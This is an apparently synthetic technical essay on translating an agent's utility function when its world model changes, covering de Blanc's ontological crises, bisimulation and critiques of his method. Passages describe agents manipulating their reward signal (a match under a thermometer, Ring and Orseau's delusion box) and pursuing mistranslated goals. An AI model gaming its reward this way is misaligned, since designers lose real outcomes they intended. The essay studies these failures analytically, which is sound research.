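# Translating utility functions between world models by isomorphism and prediction matching

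## World models, utility functions and maps between them

An agent that plans ahead needs a world model and a utility function. The world model is a set of states, with rules for how actions change the states and what observations they produce. The utility function assigns each state a number for how good it is. The function is defined only on that model's states, so if the agent adopts a better model, the function is undefined on the new states and someone has to work out what the goal means there. One family of proposals is to find a map between the two models that preserves how the states behave or what they predict, and use it to assign utilities to the new states.

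De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called the predicament an ontological crisis ("ontology" is his word for a world model). In his example, an agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Its programmers can easily specify this goal because temperature depends on the movement of atoms, which the agent's model contains. The agent then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the states at all. The formula for temperature therefore lacks the inputs it needs.

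Forbidding the agent to change its model does not help much. De Blanc's objection is that an agent with a fixed model is not very powerful. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes a stranger failure in a thought experiment. An agent wants diamond, which it defines as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and it can only consider universes made of classical atoms. After seeing the results of quantum experiments, it would conclude that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It would then try to make diamond outside the computer. The example shows that fixing the model can disconnect a goal from the real world as thoroughly as a bad translation can.

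### Finite-state world models

De Blanc works with finite-state models, which have $n$ hidden states that the agent never sees directly. At each time step, the agent emits a motor symbol (its action), the model enters a hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol (its observation). The next state depends probabilistically on the previous state and the action, while the sensor symbol depends only on the current state. The whole model therefore consists of an $n \times n$ transition matrix $T^x$ for each motor symbol $x$ and one output matrix $A$ with a row for each sensor symbol. In every matrix, each column corresponds to a current state and sums to one.

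Take a room that is either cold or warm, an agent that can heat or wait, and a thermometer that reads low or high. With cold as the first column and warm as the second, let

$$T^{\text{heat}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\quad T^{\text{wait}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

Heating a cold room warms it with probability 0.8. A warm room left alone goes cold with probability 0.5. The thermometer is right with probability 0.9. If the room starts cold and the agent heats it, the room is then cold with probability 0.2 and warm with probability 0.8, so the probability of a high reading is $0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.74$.

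These ingredients are still standard. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives an agent's world model an observation rule and a transition rule over hidden states, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists latent state, observation formation and action-conditioned dynamics. Removing the actions and adding a starting distribution gives a hidden Markov model, which statisticians have studied for decades. De Blanc also requires the old and new models to share the two alphabets of symbols, because these belong to the agent's body.

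### Carrying the utility function across

The agent wants warmth, so $U(\text{cold}) = 0$ and $U(\text{warm}) = 1$. Suppose a better model has three states: frosty, mild and hot. A translation map $\phi$ sends each new state to an old one. The new utility function is the composition $U \circ \phi$, or pullback, which applies $\phi$ to a new state and then $U$ to the result.

If $\phi$ sends frosty to cold and both mild and hot to warm, the new utilities are 0, 1 and 1. A probabilistic map can be less blunt about the middle state. It might send mild to cold with probability 0.3 and to warm with probability 0.7, in which case the pullback takes the average, $0.3 \times 0 + 0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$. De Blanc writes $\phi$ as a matrix with a row for each old state and a column for each new one, so that both calculations become a row of old utilities times a matrix:

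$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.3&0\\0&0.7&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.7&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The map runs from new states to old ones because $U$ is defined only on old states. To value a new state, the agent must first map it to an old one. A map from old to new can leave some new states without a value and give others more than one. If cold maps to frosty and warm maps to hot, mild receives no value, and if cold and warm both map to mild, it receives two. A map from new to old gives every new state exactly one number, even a state that resembles nothing in the old model, though in that case the number may mean very little.

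### Isomorphism and looser kinds of match

Any table of probabilities with the right number of rows and columns could serve as $\phi$, so the theory needs a way to tell which tables are good.

The best case is an isomorphism, a one-to-one, onto map between two models that preserves all their transitions and observations. In matrix terms, $T_0^x \phi = \phi T_1^x$ for every action $x$, and $A_0 \phi = A_1$, where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new. The first equation means that translating a state and then acting gives the same result as acting and then translating. For example, if the new model is the cold-and-warm room with its two states listed in the opposite order, the map that swaps them back is an isomorphism.

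An automorphism is an isomorphism from a model to itself, or a symmetry. For example, a world might have two identical rooms, left and right, with one action that moves the agent to the other room and a sensor that gives the same reading in both. Exchanging left and right leaves the matrices unchanged. Performing one automorphism after another gives another automorphism, and *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) proves that the automorphisms of a multi-agent decision process form a group, the algebraic structure used to describe symmetries. Symmetries in that setting can also relabel actions and observations. De Blanc's fixed alphabets rule this out, which leaves fewer symmetries.

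A homomorphism preserves structure but may map several states to one. If the room model also includes a coin that is tossed at every step and affects nothing, its two states become four, and forgetting the coin is a homomorphism back to two. The condition on transitions, which *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) credits to Ravindran and Barto, is that the probability of reaching a merged state equals the sum of the probabilities of reaching its members. Heating a cold room leads to warm-with-heads and warm-with-tails with probability 0.4 each, which add up to the 0.8 probability of reaching warm in the original model.

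Prediction matching only requires that, under the map, both models give the same probabilities for observations, even if their hidden states behave differently. It can also explain where a number like 0.7 comes from. Suppose the thermometer reads high with probability 0.1 in the frosty and cold states, 0.66 in the mild state, and 0.9 in the hot and warm states. The only mixture of cold and warm that gives 0.66 is 0.3 cold and 0.7 warm, since $0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.66$.

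Exact matches are rare, so the theory also needs a measure of how far off a map is. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution $s$ from a distribution $r$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,s)=\sum_z r(z)\log\frac{r(z)}{s(z)}.$$

Levine explains the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the average extra surprise of an observer who believes $s$ when the samples come from $r$. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For the mild state, whose readings are high with probability 0.66, the 0.3/0.7 mixture scores 0. Mapping mild wholly to warm scores about 0.21 (with natural logarithms), and mapping it wholly to cold scores about 0.91. The order of the arguments matters, since comparing warm with mild instead of mild with warm gives about 0.16. De Blanc chooses his map by minimising a sum of such divergences, in a criterion that also draws on bisimulation,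 the idea that each model can simulate the other. In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader complained that the paper never explains why it uses this measure rather than a symmetric one.

### Predictions, dynamics and reference

A good translation could mean that the two models predict the same observations, that their hidden states follow the same dynamics, or that their states refer to the same things in the world. These three meanings are easy to confuse, and the mathematics of matching covers only the first two.

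The strict standard for matching predictions covers whole sequences. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (2026) defines two hidden Markov models as output equivalent when they give every string of observations the same probability. For an agent, the comparison must also hold for every string of actions. Agreement on single readings does not guarantee agreement on sequences. Suppose a third action holds the room in whatever state it is in. The mild state then gives two high readings in a row with probability $0.66^2$, about 0.44. The 0.3/0.7 mixture of cold and warm, which matched the mild state on one reading, gives 0.57, because a room that is actually warm tends to give a high reading both times.

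Even full output equivalence does not determine the hidden states. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (2013) points out that a model with more states can generate the same process, and the room with the irrelevant coin is an example. Hayashi (2018), in *Local Equivalence Problem in Hidden Markov Model*, notes that two different transition matrices can produce the same observed behaviour, and proposes treating them as equivalent because nobody can tell them apart in practice. This is sensible for forecasting but can be disastrous for a utility function on hidden states. If the thermometer is stuck at low, a model in which heating works and a model in which heating does nothing predict exactly the same readings, but an agent that wants a warm room should care a great deal which one is right.

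Sometimes the observations determine the hidden states' dynamics, though not their labels. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) gives conditions under which the distribution of three consecutive observations fixes the transition matrix and the output distributions, up to swapping the labels of the hidden states. *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States* (2015) also allows for relabelling in its definition of an identifiable model.

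Matching the roles of states in two models still doesn't establish that the states refer to the same things. Suppose the agent discovers that its sensor wire runs to a float gauge in a water tank, and that its "heat" signal drives a pump. By coincidence, every probability is the same as before, with empty in place of cold and full in place of warm. The two models are therefore isomorphic, and the pullback gives a full tank utility 1. The agent carries on pumping, though its designers wanted a warm room, and it could not have detected the error from the matrices alone.

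Two models can also refer to the same thing without having the same structure. A classical and a quantum model of the same gas, for example, have different states and make some different predictions. De Blanc hopes that matching the structure of two models will also match what they refer to, because both describe the same reality and so should resemble it and each other. This is reasonable when both models are good, but it doesn't establish which features they will share, or whether those include the features that matter to the goal. Another reader in the forum discussion thought that such questions made the search for a specific algorithm "doomed or at least highly premature".

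### Defining utility on percepts instead

Defining utility on what the agent perceives avoids translation altogether. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, does this for AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that weighs up every computable environment. Hutter splits each percept into an ordinary observation and a reward, and defines utility as the sum of future rewards. AIXI's goal never needs reinterpreting when it switches from one hypothesis about the world to another, because the possible sequences of percepts stay the same. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, widen the class of goals to utility functions on whole histories of actions and percepts. Those functions still do not refer to hidden states, so they also need no translation when the model changes.

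De Blanc rejects this solution because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may seek to manipulate the system that produces it. For example, the room model could include a state in which the room is cold but a lit match under the thermometer makes it read high 99% of the time. An agent that values high readings expects 0.99 from lighting the match and 0.74 from heating a cold room, while an agent that values warm rooms expects 0 from the match and 0.8 from heating.

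Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give a general version of the argument. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. A reward-maximising agent that believes with probability $P$ that the box exists can expect more than $P$ from using it, by setting its reward permanently to the maximum of 1. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect less than $1 - P(1 - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it would then earn in a world that contains the box. So it will use the box once $P$ exceeds $1/(2 - \bar r)$, if not sooner. This threshold is two thirds if $\bar r$ is one half. Of the four kinds of agent they consider, only the knowledge-seeking agent does not keep using the box. They present these as arguments rather than theorems and assume unlimited computing power, but the incentive to use the box does not seem to depend on that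 assumption.

A less naive utility function over percepts could infer from the whole record of observations how warm the room probably is, and score that. This inference needs a world model and a rule for finding the room's warmth inside that model, so the translation problem remains as part of the utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) makes the dependence on a model explicit. The designer describes certain objects in advance, and the agent's utility depends on whatever matches the description in the environment model it has learned.

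That matching is the hard part. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, illustrates the problem with a diamond-making goal like the one in the Arbital article. Suppose the agent's model is an arbitrary computer program that predicts its observations well. The goal requires counting carbon atoms, but the program may model physics as quantum mechanics or something stranger, and its internal format is unknown. Soares expects an accurate program to contain something corresponding to atoms, though the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases. He cites de Blanc's paper as a preliminary look at how to find it, and calls the problem open.

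## De Blanc's method for translating a utility function

De Blanc wants the translation map $\phi$ to meet three requirements. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so renaming the states must make no difference. If the models are isomorphic, $\phi$ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, it should nearly be one. He expects near-isomorphism to occur in practice, and he includes the isomorphic case as its limit. He concedes that the isomorphic case may seem irrelevant by itself, because an agent has no reason to swap its model for an exact copy.

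### Two maps and one criterion

An isomorphism has an inverse, so de Blanc looks for two maps at once. The map $\phi$ takes new states to old ones, and the map he "fancifully" calls $\phi^{-1}$ takes old states to new ones. Both can be probabilistic, and $\phi^{-1}$ need not be the exact inverse of $\phi$.

With both maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict what action $x$ does in the new model, the agent can translate the new model's state into the old model, apply the old transition matrix and translate the result back. These steps give the matrix $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$, which should be close to $T_1^x$. Likewise, $\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}$ should be close to $T_0^x$. De Blanc takes this idea of mutual simulation from bisimulation, though a standard bisimulation is a relation between states, not a pair of probabilistic maps. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings,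 so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$, and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ close to $A_0$.

To measure closeness, de Blanc treats each column of a matrix as a probability distribution and adds up the KL divergences of the columns. The models' own matrices count as the true distributions and the translated ones as approximations. If $D_{KL}$ stands for this sum over columns, the best pair of maps minimises

$$\sum_{x}D_{KL}(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D_{KL}(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_{x}D_{KL}(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D_{KL}(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

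This formula follows the paper's verbal description. The printed version has $\phi^{-1}A_0\phi$ and $\phi A_1\phi^{-1}$ in the sensor terms, but these products are undefined. In the paper's example, $\phi^{-1}$ is 5×4 and $A_0$ is 3×4, so they cannot be multiplied in that order. The left-hand factor in each product is also unnecessary, because both models use the same sensor symbols.

For isomorphic models, the isomorphism and its true inverse make every term zero, which gives the lowest possible score. (Other maps may tie with it if the models have symmetries.) A near-isomorphism can also score well, provided that the maps can give other states small probabilities. Otherwise the score may be infinite, because a KL divergence is infinite whenever the approximation gives probability zero to something that the true distribution allows. In the cold-and-warm room, heating a warm room always leaves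 it warm. Suppose a new model is identical except that heating a warm room leaves it cold one time in a thousand. Pairing cold with cold and warm with warm then gives an infinite score, because a warm room never turns cold when heated in the old model. If $\phi^{-1}$ instead sends warm to cold with probability 0.001, the total drops to about 0.001 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

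### The long corridor

De Blanc tests the criterion on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so $U=(0,0,0,1)$. The world is deterministic, so every column of its matrices has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For a corridor of $n$ cells, the 1 in column $j$ is in row $\max(j-1,1)$ of $T^L$ and in row $\min(j+1,n)$ of $T^R$. In the output matrix $A$, the 1 is in the first row for the leftmost cell, the third row for the rightmost cell and the second row for all the others.

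The old model has $n=4$. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells, so the new model follows the same rules with $n=5$.

Intuitively, the agent should now stand at the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, it might stand one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it expected. The old utility function fits both answers, since "the right end" and "the fourth cell from the left" used to be the same place. The sensor terms decide between them. If $\phi$ mapped new cell 4 entirely to old cell 4, the translated model would predict a right-end reading in a cell where the agent sees neither end, and the penalty would be infinite.

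He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The search found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves although a larger one might. This is unsurprising. With either map held fixed, the criterion is convex in the other, so a search over one map alone would have no false bottoms to get stuck in. But the formula multiplies the two maps together, and moving from one pairing of states to a better one can require changing both at the same time. In the best result of 10 runs, $\phi^{-1}$ sends the old ends to the new ends and spreads the two interior cells with these probabilities:

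| From | To new cell 1 | To new cell 2 | To new cell 3 | To new cell 4 | To new cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 2 | 0.014 | 0.715 | 0.270 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0 |

The map $\phi$ sends the new end cells to the old end cells, new cell 2 to old cell 2, and new cell 4 to old cell 3. It splits the new middle cell almost evenly, with probability 0.503 for old cell 2 and 0.496 for old cell 3. The pullback is $(0,0,0,0,1)$, so the agent walks to the right end, as one would intuitively expect.

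That goal is an easy test, because $\phi$ splits only the middle cell, and both of the old cells it might map to have utility 0. A utility function that rises along the corridor depends more on $\phi$. Translating $U=(0,1,2,3)$ gives about $(0,1,1.495,2,3)$. The order is right, but the steps are no longer equal, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. In the old corridor, the agent was indifferent between standing in an interior cell and an even gamble on its two neighbours. In the new one, it prefers an even gamble on cells 3 and 5, worth about 2.25, to standing in cell 4, worth 2. Nothing the agent learned about the corridor seems to justify this new preference for the gamble.

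### Why the maps spread probability

The winning maps predict some moves badly. Take a move right from new cell 2. The map $\phi$ translates cell 2 to old cell 2, the old model moves the agent to old cell 3, and $\phi^{-1}$ sends old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and to new cell 3 with probability 0.283. The correct answer is cell 3, so the penalty is $-\ln 0.283$, or about 1.26 nats. Doing the same for every move from the five new cells gives these figures:

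| Starting cell | Moving left: probability of the correct cell | Penalty (nats) | Moving right: probability of the correct cell | Penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.715 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.283 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.355 | 1.04 | 0.360 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.270 | 1.31 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.715 | 0.34 | 1 | 0 |

These penalties add up to about 5.30 nats. Simulating the old model with the new one adds 1.56 and the sensor terms add 0.02, for a total of about 6.88.

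Sharper maps would do worse. Each of the five new cells is the certain result of some move, so the translated model must give each of them some probability. If $\phi^{-1}$ sent every old cell to a single new cell, it could reach at most four of the five, and missing a cell would make the penalty infinite. The map must therefore spread some old cells over several new ones.

The even split of the middle cell has a similar cause. If $\phi$ sent the middle cell wholly to old cell 2, a move left would lead to old cell 1 and then to new cell 1, giving the correct answer, new cell 2, zero probability. Sending it wholly to old cell 3 would likewise give the correct answer zero probability after a move right. If $\phi$ sends the middle cell to old cell 2 with probability $q$, the split adds $-\ln q-\ln(1-q)$ to the penalties for these two moves, and this is smallest at $q=1/2$. The utility of 1.495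 therefore comes from a compromise between two predictions, not from an estimate of how much the agent's designers would like the middle cell.

Hill-climbing also stopped slightly short of the best answer. Its $\phi^{-1}$ sends old cell 2 to the left end with probability 0.014, which worsens the score. Removing such leaks, splitting the middle cell exactly in half and dividing each interior old cell 0.71 to 0.29 lowers the score to about 6.79. The difference hardly affects the utilities, but it is a little discouraging that ten runs missed the better answer in a problem with only forty matrix entries.

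De Blanc reports that $\phi\phi^{-1}$ and $\phi^{-1}\phi$ are both close to the identity matrix, so translating a state there and back nearly recovers it. This is a fair description of the old states, where the interior ones return to themselves with probability of about 0.85 once a misprint is corrected. One entry of $\phi\phi^{-1}$ is printed as 0.137, which would make its column add up to 1.136, but multiplying the matrices gives 0.001. The description overstates how well the new states are recovered, since the middle cell returns to itself with probability 0.276 and becomes its left neighbour with probability 0.360. Utilities also blur, so an agent that adopted the five-cell model and then went back to the four-cell one by the same maps would turn $(0,1,2,3)$ into about $(0,1.12,1.85,3)$.

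Predictions over several steps can be completely wrong. After three moves right from the left end, the translated model assigns probability 1 to the agent being at the right end, but in the five-cell corridor the agent is still one cell short. The criterion compares only single steps, so it does not penalize this error, even though this is the kind of evidence that would have persuaded the agent to abandon the four-cell model.

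### Equal weights

Every column counts equally in the criterion, including columns for states the agent never visits. Suppose the new model also contains a large wing of cells behind a door that never opens. The search might accept a worse map of the corridor, where the agent spends all its time, to get a better fit in the wing. A state also counts for more if the new model splits it into near-copies, because ten near-copies get ten columns instead of one. Each state has a transition column for every action but only one sensor column, so the more actions an agent has, the less its sensors influence the translation.

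The criterion also doesn't depend on the utility function. It penalizes confusing two cells that are both worth 0 as much as an equally bad confusion between a cell worth 0 and the one cell worth 1. An obvious fix is to give more weight to errors that change utilities, or to states that the agent expects to visit. The first is easy enough to write down, but the second is awkward because the states the agent visits depend on its goal, which is what it is trying to translate.

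### The limits that de Blanc admits

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large models. A machine with twenty on/off switches has about a million states, so a pair of maps between two models of that size would have about two trillion entries. The method also covers only finite-state models with the same sensors and motors. His suggested extensions include agents whose sensors or motors change, models whose time steps differ in length, continuous models, and efficient ways to map between large models with internal structure.

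In practice, De Blanc expects an agent to spread its belief over many models, perhaps a family that the programmer has described concisely in advance. The programmer would set utilities on one model, and the method would translate them to all the others before anyone switched the agent on. Every hypothesis the programmer had foreseen would then have utilities from the start. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that the problem becomes serious when designers can no longer predict what the agent will learn, for example if it finds parts of genes that nobody knew about. A translation prepared in advance would not cover such a discovery.

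De Blanc also doubts whether uncertainty about which model is correct should be separate from uncertainty about the state of the world within a model. A designer could instead build a single model, give utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. Translation would then mean extending a partly specified utility function. One of his critics later proposed a similar approach.

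### Does the agent need to construct the map?

Thomas Colthurst's 2013 critique of the method raises a small objection and a big one. The small one is that the agent should usually treat $\phi$ as given, because evidence strong enough to make the agent adopt a new model will usually also suggest how that model relates to the old one. His example is special relativity, which restricted velocities to between $-c$ and $c$, where $c$ is the speed of light. The theory also explained how to combine velocities in that range and how to calculate a velocity from an acceleration, which provided much of the translation from the old model.

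Philosophers of science call such connections bridge laws, and the molecular theory of heat is a standard example. Pärnpuu draws on accounts of them by Ernest Nagel and Jerry Fodor, and notes that moving between two models is straightforward wherever a bridge law applies. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a version of the diamond-making machine that a bridge law would also help. Its programmers hard-code a tool that finds atoms in its first model, but the machine then switches to a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, where the tool might find no carbon at all. If so, the machine would be indifferent between all the outcomes it considers likely, and the tiny chance that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere would determine what it does. The machine would need some way to work out the right bridge law, which is that a nucleus with six protons belongs to a carbon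 atom.

Colthurst's objection is persuasive for theories that people develop by revising earlier ones, because the revision connects the two. It is weaker when an agent learns its new model from raw data. The new model can then predict better than the old one without containing anything that links their states, in which case the agent does need a method for constructing the map. Bridge laws may also be hardest to find where the change is most radical. Pärnpuu expects that the move to quantum physics would take more than reducing old categories to finer parts, and de Blanc introduced the problem with this kind of change.

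### The staircase objection

The main objection is that even with the right map, $U\circ\phi$ is probably not the utility function the agent wants. Suppose the old model is a line with positions 0 to 9, and $U(x)=x$, so the agent wants to reach the far end. It then learns that the line has 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99. The natural map $\phi$ divides by ten and rounds down, so $U\circ\phi$ is a step function, worth 0 on positions 0 to 9, 1 on 10 to 19, and so on up to 9 on 90 to 99. An agent that reaches position 90 has no reason to go further. Colthurst compares this to aliasing, the jagged effect that appears when a coarse signal is shown at a finer resolution. He would prefer a smooth function, such as $x/10$.

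However, $\phi$ is probabilistic, so the new utility can rise smoothly if the probabilities shift gradually along the line. The corridor example gives this some support, since its middle cell received a value between those of its neighbours.

But the reply shows only that a smooth result is possible. The criterion chooses $\phi$ by how well the two models predict each other, and good predictions can require a staircase. If each of the ten old positions has a distinct sensor reading, and all ten new positions in a block share the reading of the old position they came from, the sensor terms penalise any map that spreads probability into a neighbouring block. Colthurst's complaint then stands, because the agent can now distinguish positions that it used to lump together, and matching predictions does not determine which of them it should prefer.

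### Bayesian anti-aliasing and meta-preferences

Colthurst's remedy, "Bayesian anti-aliasing", begins with a prior probability distribution over all the utility functions that the agent might have on the new model. The agent adopts the most probable one that agrees with its old utility function on average. For every old state, the mean utility of the new states that map to it must equal the old utility. On the line, the new function $U'$ has to satisfy

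$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{y=10k}^{10k+9}U'(y)=k\qquad\text{for } k=0,1,\dots,9.$$

His own suggestion, $x/10$, fails this condition because its average over positions $10k$ to $10k+9$ is $k+0.45$. The corrected function is $x/10-0.45$, which runs from $-0.45$ to 9.45. Subtracting the constant changes none of the agent's choices on the line. The corrected function also goes outside the range of the old utilities, which a pullback can never do, because an average of old utilities always lies within their range.

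The outcome depends heavily on the prior. Colthurst favours smooth functions, in which states have similar utilities if the agent's actions lead from one to the other. A simple version penalises the squared difference in utility between neighbouring positions. This selects a curve that flattens out towards both ends rather than a straight line, because the constraint fixes only the average of each end block and flattening makes the differences there smaller. Penalising changes in slope instead selects $x/10-0.45$, since a straight line has none. The agent would go to position 99 with either function, but it would accept different gambles on the way.

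Colthurst calls the source of the prior "meta-preferences", meaning preferences about which utility functions to have. Besides smoothness, he suggests favouring functions that respect the symmetries of the model and functions that short, fast programs can compute. He admits that "meta-preferences" is only a name and does not explain how to construct them. Favouring simple functions is also hard to reconcile with de Blanc's requirement that only structure should count, because the length of a program depends on how the states are encoded as digital strings, and a different encoding can change which utility function is simplest.

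His example of a newly discovered resource shows why something beyond the map may be necessary. Suppose a robot is risk-averse about a resource X, so that it prefers a guaranteed amount to an even chance of twice as much. It then discovers a resource Y that was not in its old model. Its attitude to X does not determine how cautious it should be about Y, unless it learns that the two are interchangeable or its designers gave it a meta-preference that covers the case. A pullback would still assign a utility to every amount of Y, but those utilities would follow from the map without anyone having considered how cautious the robot should be. Colthurst's proposal at least makes the designers' assumptions visible, though they still have to choose the prior, which is hard.

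### What became of the method

De Blanc hoped that his paper would inspire others to develop new solutions. Nobody appears to have published an implementation of his criterion or extended it directly since, and most works that cite him address the problem rather than his solution. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) calls the paper a preliminary attempt, and asks more generally when a model's answer stays the same as the number of its variables changes. Soares credits de Blanc with introducing the problem but proposes a different approach. He suggests that a system that can infer a world model from its observations might use the same methods to infer what its training labels refer to, and then reattach the labels whenever its model improves. He thinks formalising this will require new ideas, and probably a better understanding of models that describe the world at several levels. *Embedded Agency*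 (2019) also discusses ontological crises in connection with models at different levels, which may not correspond and may contradict each other.

Pärnpuu questions whether one method could be enough, and treats the translation problem as several problems of very different difficulty. In some, the new model is more or less detailed than the old one. In others, the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. For example, pointing a finger can be harmless in one culture and insulting in another. The corridor is a mild case of the first kind, so success there is weak evidence that the method would work on the rest.

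An agent would also need to know when a translation has failed. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the designer's description of an object may match nothing in the learned model, and then the agent fails or keeps searching. De Blanc's search always returns its best pair of maps, however poor they are, and he sets no score above which the agent should reject them. The corridor maps count as a success at 6.88 nats, but the score is a total that grows with the number of states and actions, so it is hard to compare between different pairs of models. The agent could therefore adopt a badly distorted utility function without warning. Stuart Armstrong began to examine the consequences of such failures in 2011.

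## Bisimulation and bisimulation metrics

De Blanc took the word "bisimulation" from computer science, where two states are bisimilar if they look the same now and their futures match at every step. By the time he wrote, researchers had turned this yes-or-no relation into a distance between states and proved a limit on how much the values of two nearby states can differ. His criterion gives a total score for a pair of maps, but it doesn't provide a similar limit on differences in value.

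### States with matching futures

Larsen and Skou introduced probabilistic bisimulation in 1991, building on work by Park and Milner on systems without probabilities. In 2003, Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to Markov decision processes, where the agent sees the state directly and receives a numerical reward $r_s^a$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A reward is like a utility that the agent collects at every step, so a utility function $U$ on states gives $r_s^a=U(s)$ for every action $a$.

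Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, which first appeared in 2004, state the definition for these models. It concerns ways of sorting the states into classes. A sorting is a bisimulation if any two states $s$ and $s'$ in the same class satisfy, for every action $a$,

$$r_s^a=r_{s'}^a\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{u\in C}P_{su}^a=\sum_{u\in C}P_{s'u}^a\ \text{ for every class } C.$$

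This means that the two states have the same reward and the same probability of moving into each class. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same class. For de Blanc's models, a state can be labeled with its distribution of sensor readings instead of its reward. To compare two models, one combines their states into a single model with no transitions between the two original sets of states.

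The definition refers to the classes it defines, but it is not circular. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) describes bisimulation as a greatest fixed point, which means that states count as equivalent until a difference in labels or transitions distinguishes them. In the room with an irrelevant coin, no such difference exists between warm-with-heads and warm-with-tails, so they are bisimilar. Merging such pairs gives the homomorphism back to the two-state room.

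Bisimilar states produce the same sequences of observations with the same probabilities, but states that do this aren't always bisimilar. The textbook counterexample involves branching, and a probabilistic version uses two drinks machines. Each takes a coin, hums, and then gives tea or coffee with equal probability. Machine A makes its random choice after humming. Machine B makes it when the coin drops, so it hums in one of two hidden states, one that always leads to tea and one that always leads to coffee. Both machines produce coin, hum, tea half the time and coin, hum, coffee the other half. But A's humming state leads to tea with probability 0.5, while B's two humming states lead to it with probabilities 1 and 0. A's humming state is therefore not bisimilar to either of B's, so the starting states aren't bisimilar either. If the designers value a machine being already committed to tea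 while it hums, their goal depends on a distinction between humming states that exists in B but not in A.

### Partition refinement

Givan, Dean and Greig also gave an algorithm for finding the classes. It starts with all the states in one block and splits them by label. It then splits any block whose members have different probabilities of moving into some other block, and repeats this until nothing changes. According to Ferns and colleagues, the number of operations grows with the number of actions times the cube of the number of states, which is far fewer than checking every possible way to sort the states into blocks would take.

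De Blanc's two corridors make a good test. The old corridor has cells 1 to 4 and the new one has cells 1′ to 5′. Each cell is labelled with its sensor reading (left end, neither or right end).

| Step | Blocks |
|---|---|
| Start | {1, 2, 3, 4, 1′, 2′, 3′, 4′, 5′} |
| Split by reading | {1, 1′} {2, 3, 2′, 3′, 4′} {4, 5′} |
| Split by moves | {1, 1′} {2, 2′} {3, 4′} {3′} {4, 5′} |
| Split by moves | {1, 1′} {2} {2′} {3} {4′} {3′} {4, 5′} |
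| Split by moves | {1} {1′} {2} {2′} {3} {4′} {3′} {4} {5′} |

The first split by moves separates the new middle cell from the other interior cells, because it is the only one with interior neighbours on both sides. The next split separates cell 2 from cell 2′, since a move right from 2 leads to a cell beside the right end and a move right from 2′ leads to the middle cell. It also separates cell 3 from cell 4′, for the mirror-image reason. The last split separates the end cells of the old corridor from those of the new one, because their neighbours are now in different blocks. No cell of the old corridor is therefore bisimilar to any cell of the new one.

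The result also holds for long corridors. An agent's future observations from a cell depend on the cell's distances to the two ends, which add up to one less than the number of cells. A corridor of 1,000 cells and one of 1,001 therefore have no bisimilar cells either, although an agent starting at the left end would have to walk 999 steps to tell which corridor it was in.

Small changes in probabilities can also break bisimilarity. Ferns and colleagues give an example with four states and one action, in which only a state $v$ may pay a reward. If $v$ pays nothing, all four states are bisimilar. If it pays anything, two other states $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar only if they have exactly the same probability of moving to $v$. When the reward is tiny and the probabilities differ slightly, merging $s$ and $t$ would be harmless, but they are not bisimilar. An agent usually estimates its probabilities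 from data, so two models learned separately from the same world would rarely be bisimilar.

### Turning the relation into a distance

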